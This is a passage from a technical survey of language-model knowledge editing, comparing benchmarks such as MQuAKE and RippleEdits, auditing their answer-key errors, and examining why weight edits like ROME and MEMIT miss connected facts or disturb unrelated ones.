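*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports the newest scores, for GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieval, which looks up the relevant edit and puts it in the prompt, scored highest on both models, at 0.396 and 0.438 respectively. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit scored 0.168, ROME scored 0.145, and WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory, scored 0.142. This ranking agrees with the 2023 result that edits kept as text reach connected facts best.

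ROME on GPT-J scored below 0.23 in this test, while Cohen and colleagues had reported averages of 48 to 58 percent for the same method on the same model. A gap that large must come from how the researchers selected or scored the questions, so the newer figures don't show progress or decline.

The *SUIT* (2025) results, on 100 Popular edits, are also hard to reconcile with the others. MEMIT scored 0.13 on subject aliasing in *SUIT* but 1.00 on both of Park and Jo's ordinary models. A successfully edited model nearly always recognizes the subject's other names, so the *SUIT* test may have counted failed edits, or MEMIT may have damaged the model. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and *SUIT*'s own method all scored exactly zero on the second kind of composition, whereas weight-editing methods scored between 5 and 42 percent on it in the Popular group in 2023. Since all three methods scored zero, the problem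 is more likely to be in the questions or the scoring than in the methods.

Researchers also choose their samples differently. *The Anatomy of an Edit* uses 120 Popular edits, chosen to provide enough questions for both kinds of composition, because many edits have questions for only one kind. *MetaKE* (2026) tests LLaMA3-8B on the whole Popular group and finds that its method improves on AlphaEdit.

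### MQuAKE and chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on multi-hop questions. Suppose an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. Answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" then takes two hops, from the United Kingdom to Sunak and from Sunak to his wife, Akshata Murty. The edit changes only the first hop, but that also changes the final answer. An edited model that still names the previous prime minister's spouse has learned the new fact but doesn't use it to answer the connected question.

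The benchmark's chains have two, three or four hops and use 37 common relations. GPT-3.5 wrote three phrasings of each question. The main part has more than 9,000 cases with false facts, but most researchers use a subset of 3,000, with 1,000 for each chain length. A second part has 1,868 cases based on real changes, with one edit each. Three quarters of the questions in this part take only two hops.

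MQuAKE includes only facts that GPT-J could recall, so other models are tested on those facts whether or not they know them. It also counts a case as solved if the model answers any one of three phrasings correctly. A model that answers each phrasing correctly 20 percent of the time could therefore score anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how much its successes overlap. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports accuracy per question as well as per case, which makes this inflation visible.

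In the original tests, edited models could usually recall the new facts but did very badly on the multi-hop questions. Some of the methods in *MQuAKE* get worse as chains grow, but MEND and the unedited model don't follow this pattern. One would expect longer chains to be harder, because a model that got each hop right 90 percent of the time, independently, would correctly answer 81 percent of two-hop questions and 66 percent of four-hop ones.

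Newer figures are just as irregular. In Wizwand's *Multi-hop Knowledge Editing on MQuAKE CF v2*, a secondhand listing from December 2025, the best editing method, EtCon, scored 24.2 on two-hop questions, 14.6 on three-hop and 33.3 on four-hop. AlphaEdit fell steadily from 13.9 on two hops to 9.5 on four, and MEMIT stayed below 2 throughout. The unedited model also did best on four hops, scoring 85.4, compared with 69.1 on two. The four-hop questions in this dataset are evidently not the hardest, perhaps because many have easily guessed answers. In the tests by Detkov and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy fell steeply as the number of facts increased.

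The edit's position in the chain may be more informative. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) splits two-hop MQuAKE questions into 240 in which the edit affects the first hop and 359 in which it affects the second, much like the two kinds of composition in RippleEdits. It also scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the full question separately. A model that gets both hops right but the full question wrong is failing to combine them.

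### Errors in MQuAKE's answer key

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited MQuAKE in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that many of its answers are wrong. The main cause is that each case assumes only its own edits, while researchers usually apply the edits from many cases at once. For example, one case makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, while another relies on his real citizenship. A model that has learned the edit and reasons correctly from it will be marked wrong on the second case.

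When all 3,000 cases are edited, such clashes affect 998 of them, or a third. When 100 are edited, they affect only 14. Zhong and colleagues also report that 100 edits contaminate up to 76 percent of the cases whose own facts have not been edited. The original test procedure leaves those cases out, but they matter for checking that edits leave other answers unchanged, which Zhong and colleagues argue everyone should do.

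Other errors are simpler. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" is meant to be about his employer's religion, so a model that answers the question as written can be marked wrong. Three cases are inconsistent about whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang, and four are duplicates.

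Several groups have tried to repair MQuAKE. *DeepEdit* (2024) dropped the cases that other edits had broken, leaving 2,002 of the original 3,000. It also added a harder set of 429 cases with four relevant edits each, because more than 60 percent of the original cases had at most two. MQuAKE's creators then released a second version that removes the clashes between edited cases but keeps the incomplete questions. Zhong and colleagues rewrote all the questions and, for each one, hid any conflicting edits from other cases. Hiding edits works only for methods that store them outside the weights, so methods that change the weights have a separate set of 6,334 cases.

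The repairs affect stronger methods most. Zhong and colleagues tested two methods that keep edits outside the model, MeLLo from MQuAKE's creators and their own GWalk. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, GWalk's accuracy was 36.1 percent on the original data, 41.0 on the second version and 57.4 on the remastered one. MeLLo stayed between 14 and 15 percent on all three. A weak method would fail most of the faulty questions even after they were corrected, so the errors had made the gap between the two methods look smaller than it was.

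Some methods had also overfit to the benchmark. PokeMQA trains its components on MQuAKE cases outside the standard 3,000, but both groups use the same 37 relations. On the set of 6,334, again with Vicuna-7B, it correctly answered 30.8 percent of the edited cases in the training portion and 3.3 percent of those in the test portion. GWalk, which needs no such training, fell less, from 62.1 to 44.6 percent. PokeMQA also answered only 1.6 percent of the unedited cases correctly, a failure that testing on edited cases alone would have missed.

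Newer benchmarks are designed to test a wider range of effects. *ChainEdit* does not use MQuAKE because MQuAKE mainly tests joining simple facts, not wider logical consequences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *UniEdit*, an open-domain benchmark, because earlier ones covered few subjects and few kinds of ripple effect. ELKEN edits whole events. There is also some evidence that newer models do better than the old scores suggest. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* tested four models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on the EVOKE benchmark and found that they could often combine an edited fact with others, even when ROME or MEMIT had clearly overfitted them to the new answer.

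## Why an edit misses connected facts and disturbs others

A weight edit changes numbers in a few of the network's matrices, so the answer about Messi's league changes only if it depends on those numbers too. Answers that should stay the same may also depend on them. Missed ripple effects and side effects could therefore have the same cause, which is that an edit affects facts stored close to the edited one, and these need not be the facts logically connected to it. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, though mostly correlational. The explanation is incomplete, because a model can store a new fact and still fail to use it in reasoning.

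### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used gradients to measure how close two facts are in storage. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how that probability would respond to a small change in each weight. If two answers have similar gradients, the same weight changes raise or lower both. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

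GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇θ P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇θ P(a_y | q_y))

Here x is the fact to edit, y is a connected fact, q and a are the question and original answer for each, and θ is the model's weights. In the running example, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian, so x is his American citizenship. The connected fact y could be that he speaks English, which should change to Arabic.

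A first-order approximation shows why the cosine should matter. If an edit changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the probability of the answer to y changes by roughly ∇θ P(a_y | q_y) · Δθ. When Δθ lies along the gradient for x, this change is proportional to the cosine. At a cosine of zero, the edit has almost no effect on y, even if y logically depends on the edited fact. ROME and MEMIT do not move the weights exactly along this gradient, so for them the argument is only a rough guide.

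To test the measure, Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, mostly with the Popular edits from RippleEdits. They sampled 50 responses to each connected question, counted how many contained the right answer, and measured how much the edit raised that answer's log-probability. GradSim correlated with these scores, with a Pearson coefficient of up to 0.85. But the data points fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either, so 0.85 may overstate how well it ranks individual facts.

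The formula also uses only the old answers, so a high value suggests that "English" will weaken when "United States" does, but not that "Arabic" will replace it.

For facts that an edit should leave alone, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with GradSim. They take this to confirm that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. But the storage idea predicts a correlation here too, because shared weights should also carry an edit to facts that ought to stay fixed. The choice of measurement may partly explain the result, since they recorded whether each answer became more or less likely, and shared weights could make some answers more likely and others less likely. GradSim does correlate with the size of a change when its direction is ignored, as the CLaRE results below show.

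### Negation and other failures

Qin and colleagues also examined three kinds of failure, which their abstract associates with very low GradSim. Only one of them, the failure to carry an edit from one language to another, fits that description well. The team edited Baichuan, a bilingual model, in Chinese or English and questioned it in the other language. GradSim values were mostly near zero, and the model did poorly.

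Edited models mishandle negation when a sentence and its negation have very similar gradients. After the citizenship edit, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the probabilities for the plain and negated sentences rise almost in proportion. GradSim predicts this because it measures how strongly two answers move together, not whether they should. A high GradSim can therefore accompany a correct update, such as Messi's league changing with his club, or a failure to handle the word "not".

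Qin and colleagues use the term "over-ripple errors" for cases where the model repeats the edit's new answer in response to a question that has a different answer. For example, after an edit whose new answer is "Syria", the model may also say "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. They compared the gradient for each candidate answer to the language question with the gradient for the edited fact, and found that the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar than the gradient for "Arabic". The wrong answer's high similarity and the right answer's low similarity therefore both help explain the error.

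Gradients are also an imperfect measure of where a model stores a fact. Qin and colleagues supported using them by showing that three phrasings of a fact about DiCaprio's currency have similar gradient sizes across the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B. This suggests that the phrasings depend on the same layers, but each layer has many millions of weights, so two facts could use the same layer without sharing many of them.

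### Stored facts that the model does not use

A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied this by fine-tuning models on biomedical and academic facts. Before fine-tuning, the models knew at most about 6 percent of these facts. One training question asked which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asked which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The test question, which was not in the training data, asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

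After training on 1,000 facts at once, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97 percent of them but answered only 5 to 18 percent of the chained questions correctly. They answered 77 to 98 percent correctly when asked what two entities have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. But the answer to each of these questions is also the answer to two training questions, so a model can get it right by repeating what it memorized.

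To find out where the chained questions went wrong, Dai and colleagues developed a procedure called self-patching:

1. Run the model on a chained question and save the hidden states (the vectors that each layer passes on) for the entity the chain starts from, here "embryo".
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite that entity's state at one layer with its saved state from another layer.
3. Check whether the model now gives the right answer.
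4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used for ROME needs a run in which the model answers correctly. Self-patching moves a state to another layer within the same run, so it also works on questions the model gets wrong. It adds no outside information, so if the model then gives the right answer, the network probably already had what it needed, but not where its later steps could use it.

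The table shows the percentage of chained biomedical questions that three of the models answered correctly. In one control, the researchers inserted the state of an entity from an unrelated question. In another, they asked the model to write out its reasoning in two steps.

| Model | No intervention | Unrelated state | Written reasoning | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 44.0 |
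| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 19.4 | 39.0 | 50.4 |

The last column is an upper bound, because Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 pairs. The control put an unrelated state back into the same layer it came from, so it had only 36 chances per question. Some of the difference between 18.4 and 54.2 percent could therefore come from the number of attempts. Written reasoning gets only one attempt, yet in the largest of these models it comes fairly close to self-patching.

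Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but never learned to answer the chained question, patching the entity's tokens recovered the answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a random token. States copied from the simple training question also worked at much the same layers as states from the chained question, with a correlation of 0.80 across layer pairs.

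The most effective patches all put a state from an early or late layer into the middle layers. Late states may help because the model finishes retrieving the first fact only after the middle layers have run, so moving the result back allows those layers to process it. This does not explain why early states also help. Dai and colleagues conclude that the information is present in both the early and late layers but does not fit the computation in the middle layers. States moved into late layers had no effect because, by then, the model's computation has moved to the last token of the question.

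Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan during training, teaching the model only the facts behind one question per run. In runs that eventually succeeded, patching often worked as soon as the model had memorized the facts. At that point, patching some pair of layers fully restored the answer in 73 percent of 26 such runs with LLaMA-3.1-8B, while the unpatched model was right in 12 percent. Patching then worked for more and more layer pairs until the model answered correctly without it. In the failed runs, this spread stopped partway. They attribute this to the training error, which is close to zero once a model has memorized its training answers and so gives the network little push to reorganize itself.

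These experiments differ from a typical edit in two ways. Both facts in each chain were new, whereas Messi's new league depends on one new fact and one old one. The new facts also didn't replace answers the models had already learned. The results are therefore direct evidence about adding facts by fine-tuning, but only suggestive about replacing facts with ROME or MEMIT.

### Facts that new learning can build on

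The old facts that an edit has to combine with may also differ in how usable they are. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by attaching arbitrary labels to facts a model had already learned, such as which continent a city is in. They assigned "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia, then trained the model on sentences from an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The sentences never mentioned continents, so if the model also gives Munich a crab, it must have used what it had already learned about where the cities are.

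They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on new subjects varied widely between relations. To predict that success, they measured how well a simple classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's hidden state for the subject before this training. The classifier reduces the state to 16 numbers and scores each answer with a weighted sum of them, so it can read only information that the model encodes linearly. Its score is its accuracy on subjects it has not seen, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

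Within each model, this score correlated with success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92. Mehri and Schütze then controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in a large text corpus. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Recall alone correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for linear encoding.

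The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed the city in Asia. When the researchers translated errors back in this way, 21.5 percent matched one of the classifier's top three answers, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. For the original model's own top three answers, 11.5 percent matched, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

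The study concerns patterns a model can guess rather than ripple effects, since nothing about the novel logically requires Munich's emblem to be a crab. It is also correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not change how linearly a model encoded a relation and then retrain it. Still, it raises a doubt about the usual check that a model knows the linking fact, such as Inter Milan's league, because a model could pass and still encode the fact in a form that new learning does not build on.

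### Side effects on facts with similar representations

If edits spread through storage, they should also damage unrelated facts. Wang and colleagues looked for such damage in GPT2-XL, using 30,319 facts from a public knowledge graph. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a sentence a lower probability. They then compared how well the damage was predicted by the number of links between a fact and the edit in the knowledge graph and by the similarity of their embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the model).

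Distance in the knowledge graph did not consistently predict the damage. After 200 MEMIT edits to closely linked facts, perplexity fell by an average of 0.66 for the edits' direct neighbors and rose by 2.61 for facts with no connection to them. Embedding similarity was a better predictor in this case, as perplexity rose by 1.18 for the most similar facts and fell by 0.80 for unconnected ones. But it was not always reliable. After 50 ROME edits to closely linked facts, perplexity rose by 90 for facts with no link to the edits in the similarity graph, slightly more than the rise of 82 for the most similar facts.

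Baser and colleagues obtained clearer results with CLaRE, a measure that compares hidden states from a single layer:

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at the last token of fact i's subject, taken from the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts. This layer is usually about a third of the way through the network. Computing hᵢ takes only part of one forward pass and no gradient. For Llama3-8B, hᵢ takes up about 16 kilobytes per fact, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. Because these models process text from left to right, hᵢ cannot reflect the relation if the subject opens the sentence, so CLaRE cannot distinguish two such facts about the same subject.

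The small vectors let Baser and colleagues compare all 11,427 facts in a collection they assembled from three existing datasets. For the test against GradSim, they sampled 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited control fact for each model. They applied five editing methods. For each control fact, they measured how much the log-probability of its original answer changed and how much the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token, shifted in total. The table shows the range of Spearman (rank) correlations across the five methods.

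| Model | Log-probability: GradSim | Log-probability: CLaRE | Logit shift: GradSim | Logit shift: CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, by 62 percent on average. But the correlations are probably higher than they would be for random pairs, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of logit shifts. They also report conflicting figures. In their layer-by-layer analysis, which is supposed to use the same pairs and the same layer, CLaRE's correlation with the logit shift in Llama3 is only 0.62 to 0.71, though this is still well above GradSim's.

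Most pairs of facts had a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6. Below about 0.7, an edit to one fact barely affected the other, but above that the effects grew quickly. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was above this threshold with 1,257 other facts. One cluster of similar facts in the same model covered 397 subjects, and 88 percent of its links connected facts about different subjects. A test that checks only other facts about the edited subject would therefore miss many of the facts the edit could affect.

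An edit can leave a highly similar fact almost unchanged. In GPT2-XL, the facts about the Danish and Swedish capitals had a similarity of 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Some of the other exceptions that Baser and colleagues list are less convincing. For example, Baser and colleagues describe a log-probability change of 2.12 as minimal, but if they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability changed by a factor of about eight.

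CLaRE also measures both wanted and unwanted changes, so a high score can indicate either a ripple effect or a side effect.

### Errors up to five hops away

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on FactProp, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They taught each model a false fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, and mixed 150 questions about the new fact with 500 unrelated ones to protect other knowledge. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five hops and measured the flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

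Pooled over all distances, the flip rates were:

| Model | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 21.3% |

Zhang and colleagues write that larger models were paradoxically less stable at long range and that the smallest was the most resistant. The pooled rates don't fit this well, because the largest model had the lowest rate and the middle model did worst within the Qwen family.

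In a separate test with 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 93.9 percent one hop from the edited fact and still 74.6 percent five hops away. The training procedure may explain such widespread damage better than connections between facts do. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 100 CounterFact edits at once, it lost 89.9 percent of its correct answers about entities that did not appear in the edits.

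The more distinctive finding is that popular facts flipped more often than rare ones in all four models. Zhang and colleagues define a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the graph that have the same object, so a fact whose answer is "United States" is popular even if its subject is obscure. (In RippleEdits, "Popular" refers to the subject instead.) Updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B.

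Similar names do not explain these errors. Pairs of entities with nearly identical names had a flip rate of 63.5 percent, but they were under 1 percent of the pairs, and the overall correlation between name similarity and flipping was only 0.05. Zhang and colleagues suspect that popular facts share retrieval pathways with many others. In the three models they examined for this, updates to popular facts changed the models' attention to neighboring entities more than updates to rare facts did. The pattern held only at one hop, and they do not treat it as evidence of a general cause. A simpler possibility is that models sometimes get a popular answer right because it is a good default guess, which fine-tuning easily changes.

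### How an edit can distort the network's geometry

Similarity scores predict where damage will occur, but not how the representations change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, built an artificial world where they could observe this change directly. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders, with relations such as "two steps clockwise from". They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings. Editing one fact distorted a ring, sometimes destroying it, and moved the representations of entities that the edit did not mention.

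The distortion grew with the distance between the old answer and the new one along the circle. Nishi and colleagues found similar effects in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week, which these models also represent in a circle. They report that the degree of distortion predicts how much accuracy the model loses.

A circle may be an unusually fragile case. If one entity gets a new neighbor and everything else stays the same, no circular arrangement fits the edited facts. Messi's transfer disrupts less, because only his club changes and the clubs stay in the same leagues.

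Ren and colleagues propose a more general explanation, based on the fact that a network's hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Take n hidden states from one layer, subtract their average and arrange them as the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then gives a set of perpendicular directions uₖ, each with a singular value σₖ. The typical size of the signal along uₖ is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts a hidden state by Δh, the part of the shift along uₖ is cₖ = uₖ · Δh, and its size relative to the normal signal is

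Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

When Rₖ is above 1, the edit has moved the state further along that direction than the signal normally varies. For a shift of a given size, Rₖ is largest where σₖ is smallest, so even a small edit can swamp a weak signal. The analysis depends on three assumptions:

- The hidden states have "collapsed", meaning that some directions have extremely small singular values.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect.
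- The directions uₖ stay roughly the same while edits accumulate.

The measurements support the first assumption only in part. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest. But in the measured layers from 5 to 25, the effective number of dimensions is 76 to 80 percent of 4,096, so there is little sign of a general collapse. The third assumption is the weakest. Ren and colleagues found that the directions with small singular values, which the theory is mainly about, shift quickly as edits accumulate. They argue that this instability makes the real damage worse than the theory predicts.

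In the derivation for repeated edits, the distortion after T edits is about T times the distortion after one. This is a worst case in which every edit pushes in the same direction. If the pushes were random and independent, the distortion would typically grow only with the square root of T, so 100 edits would cause about 10 times the distortion of one edit.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not show that weak directions carry anything the model needs. To connect distortion with behavior, they correlated Rₖ with performance over a series of edits. For portability, the Spearman correlation was −0.81 with MEMIT and −0.86 with ROME, but with AlphaEdit it was 0.35 and not significant. Since both distortion and errors tend to increase with the number of edits, they could correlate even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

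### Which explanations have causal tests

The evidence for GradSim, CLaRE, linear encoding and dimensional collapse is all correlational. A direct test of the storage idea would be to change how similar two facts are inside a network, then check whether editing one affects the other differently. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Baser and colleagues did this, and both acknowledge that they have not shown causation. Nishi and colleagues come closer, because they chose the edits themselves and could show that larger ones caused more distortion, but their evidence linking distortion to lost accuracy is still correlational.

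Zhang and colleagues tested the role of popularity by penalizing changes to the model's output on 100 questions, called anchors, during training and varying how they chose them. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average flip rate was 79.8 percent without anchors, 74.7 with random ones, 71.6 with rare facts and 68.0 with popular facts. Popular anchors lowered the rate most, but rare ones also beat random ones, which popularity alone does not explain. In one test on Gemma-4-31B-it with MQuAKE edits, random anchors raised the flip rate from 9.3 to 35.1 percent, so results with this method may vary a lot between runs. The experiment shows that the choice of anchors affects the flip rate, but not why popular facts are vulnerable.

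The self-patching study has the strongest causal evidence, since Dai and colleagues changed the hidden states directly and saw the answers change. They also turned their explanation into a training method that needs no patching afterwards. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty on the difference between the entity's state in a middle layer and its state in a later one:

L = L_answer + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

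L_answer is the ordinary training error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method holds the late state fixed as a target, so training pulls the middle layer toward it. Training still used only single facts, with no chained questions.

With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions rose in all four models, from 8.5 to 16.6 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. The two Llama models improved by only about a fifth. Accuracy kept rising after the models had memorized the facts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made no further progress after that point. This fits the view that fine-tuning stops too early to reorganize the network. On Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty had no effect when applied to the tokens just before the entity, and little effect when applied between two late layers.

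However, the results are sensitive to the choice of layers. In pilot runs on the same model, pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 raised accuracy to 15.9 percent, while a single run that pulled it toward layer 9 left the model unable to recall most of its training facts. Even with the best pair of layers, Qwen2.5-3B recalled 98 percent of the new facts but failed more than 80 percent of the questions that combined them.

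## Editing the connected facts together

If changing Messi's club does not change the model's answer about his league, an editor can work out the new league separately and write it into the weights as a second edit. *ChainEdit* automates this with rules about how facts depend on each other, and it greatly raises scores on questions about an edit's logical consequences. But the rules have exceptions, and applying them often requires several edits to the same subject at once, which MEMIT and similar methods handle badly.

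### ChainEdit step by step

The method has five steps:

1. **Mine rules from a knowledge graph.** The researchers took the relations in RippleEdits and sampled 10,000 Wikidata triples for each. They then looked for other paths, up to three relations long, that often connect the same two entities. Many people are citizens of the country they were born in, for instance, so "born in" followed by "city of" becomes a candidate rule for nationality. This produced 3,120 candidates.
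2. **Filter the rules.** A language model rates each rule on a five-level scale, and the method keeps those it calls "True" or "Usually True". The researchers also made a final selection by hand.
3. **Match the edit.** Each rule becomes one or more instructions that name a triggering relation and the new triple to generate.
4. **Query the model for the linking fact.** The model that is about to receive the edit supplies any missing entity from memory.
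5. **Edit the batch.** An ordinary editing method, such as MEMIT, writes the original edit and the generated triples into the weights together.

Suppose the model gives Rose as Alice's mother, and an edit changes Alice's father to a man called Carol. Under one rule, a person's mother is their father's spouse. The model completes "The spouse of Carol is" with "Mary", so the method generates (Alice, mother, Mary) and edits both Alice's father and her mother.

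The rule fails for step-parents. If Carol married Mary after Alice was born, Mary is Alice's stepmother. The same rule also produces an instruction for edits to a man's spouse, so an edit about a widower's second marriage would make his new wife the mother of his children. The filter allows such errors because it only requires a rule to be usually true. Another rule rated "Usually True" puts every place on the same continent as its country, which is wrong for French Guiana.

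Even a rule without exceptions doesn't determine which fact to hold fixed as the deduction anchor. ChainEdit keeps Carol's marriage to Mary and changes Alice's mother, though the rule would also allow keeping Alice's mother and changing Carol's marriage. When an edit makes two people siblings, either could take the other's father, so the researchers write an instruction for each option and leave the choice to the user or another system.

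If the model answers the linking query with the wrong spouse, the method writes that mistake into the weights as a new fact about Alice. If Carol is unmarried, the prompt still encourages the model to name a spouse. The method also can't delete facts, because every instruction generates a triple, so it can't remove the fact that Messi captains Inter Miami after his transfer.

### What the gain of over 30 percent means

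The researchers tested ChainEdit on the Popular edits in RippleEdits, undoing each edit before making the next. They combined it with four editing methods, including LoRA and MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT described below. The table shows the scores in percent without and with ChainEdit.

| Model and method | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7 | 38.0 → 41.9 |
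| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 → 61.5 | 40.1 → 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning | 19.2 → 65.5 | 39.8 → 60.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 23.7 → 65.7 | 45.6 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MEMIT | 22.1 → 55.8 | 40.6 → 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge | 22.3 → 61.5 | 38.6 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuning | 16.5 → 55.6 | 42.6 → 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, LoRA | 17.6 → 59.6 | 29.1 → 33.6 |

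The abstract of *ChainEdit* reports an improvement of "more than 30%" in logical generalization, meaning percentage points. Scores rose by 34 to 46 points, to between 2.5 and 3.4 times their original values. The low starting scores are plausible, since *SUIT* reports 18.8 percent for MEMIT and 21.0 percent for AlphaEdit on 100 Popular edits.

However, these gains don't show that the edited models reason better. The researchers mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits, and the benchmark computes its answers by applying similar rules to the same database. ChainEdit therefore often writes the tested fact directly into the weights. On questions that combine the edit with another fact, MEMIT gained only 3.1 points on Llama and 2.2 on Qwen, though LoRA gained about 9 on both.

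The fine-tuning baseline for Llama also looks like an error. Its scores are within 0.3 points of those for MEMIT-Merge on every measure except reliability, where they are still close. On the paper's three modified versions of the benchmark, fine-tuning alone scored 69 to 70 percent for relation specificity, and adding ChainEdit lowered this to between 48 and 59. The apparent gain in relation specificity from 39.8 to 60.2 is therefore probably a loss, which weakens the claim that ChainEdit leaves other facts intact.

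One modified version put the linking fact in the question's prompt. Without ChainEdit, this raised the score of Llama edited with MEMIT-Merge from 33.2 to 68.4 percent on questions that combine facts, but only from 19.3 to 33.1 percent on logical generalization. Telling the model who Carol's spouse is apparently doesn't lead it to conclude that she is Alice's mother. This is the best argument for writing an edit's consequences into the weights.

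The filtering step mattered less than the rules. On Qwen, with about 180 rules, choosing the rules by the language model's ratings instead of their frequency in Wikidata raised logical generalization by 7 points with MEMIT-Merge, but by less than 2 with the other three methods.

### Why edits to one subject interfere

ChainEdit lowered MEMIT's success rate on the original edit from 99.8 to 90.0 percent on Llama and from 99.0 to 87.4 percent on Qwen. Locate-then-edit methods perform worse when several edits share a subject, as the edits to Alice's father and mother do.

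Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, studied this problem with a new benchmark, S²RKE, which averages 4.9 edits per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They applied six editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B, either making all the edits to one subject or giving each edit a different subject. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when all the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons performed similarly in both cases, but were less effective to begin with.

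Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits damaged earlier ones by comparing sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences where they had different subjects. The first edit survived much less well when the last one had the same subject. The keys of two edits to the same subject also had a cosine similarity close to 1.

Duan and colleagues show the size of the drop in charts, and Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) give exact figures in *MEMIT-Merge*. They took 100 relations and objects from Wikidata and attached them either to one name, John Smith, or to 100 different names. Across four models, when MEMIT made all 100 edits at once, 99 to 100 percent succeeded with different names but only 27 to 38 percent with John Smith. The success rate dropped sharply with just two edits to John Smith and was below 50 percent with ten.

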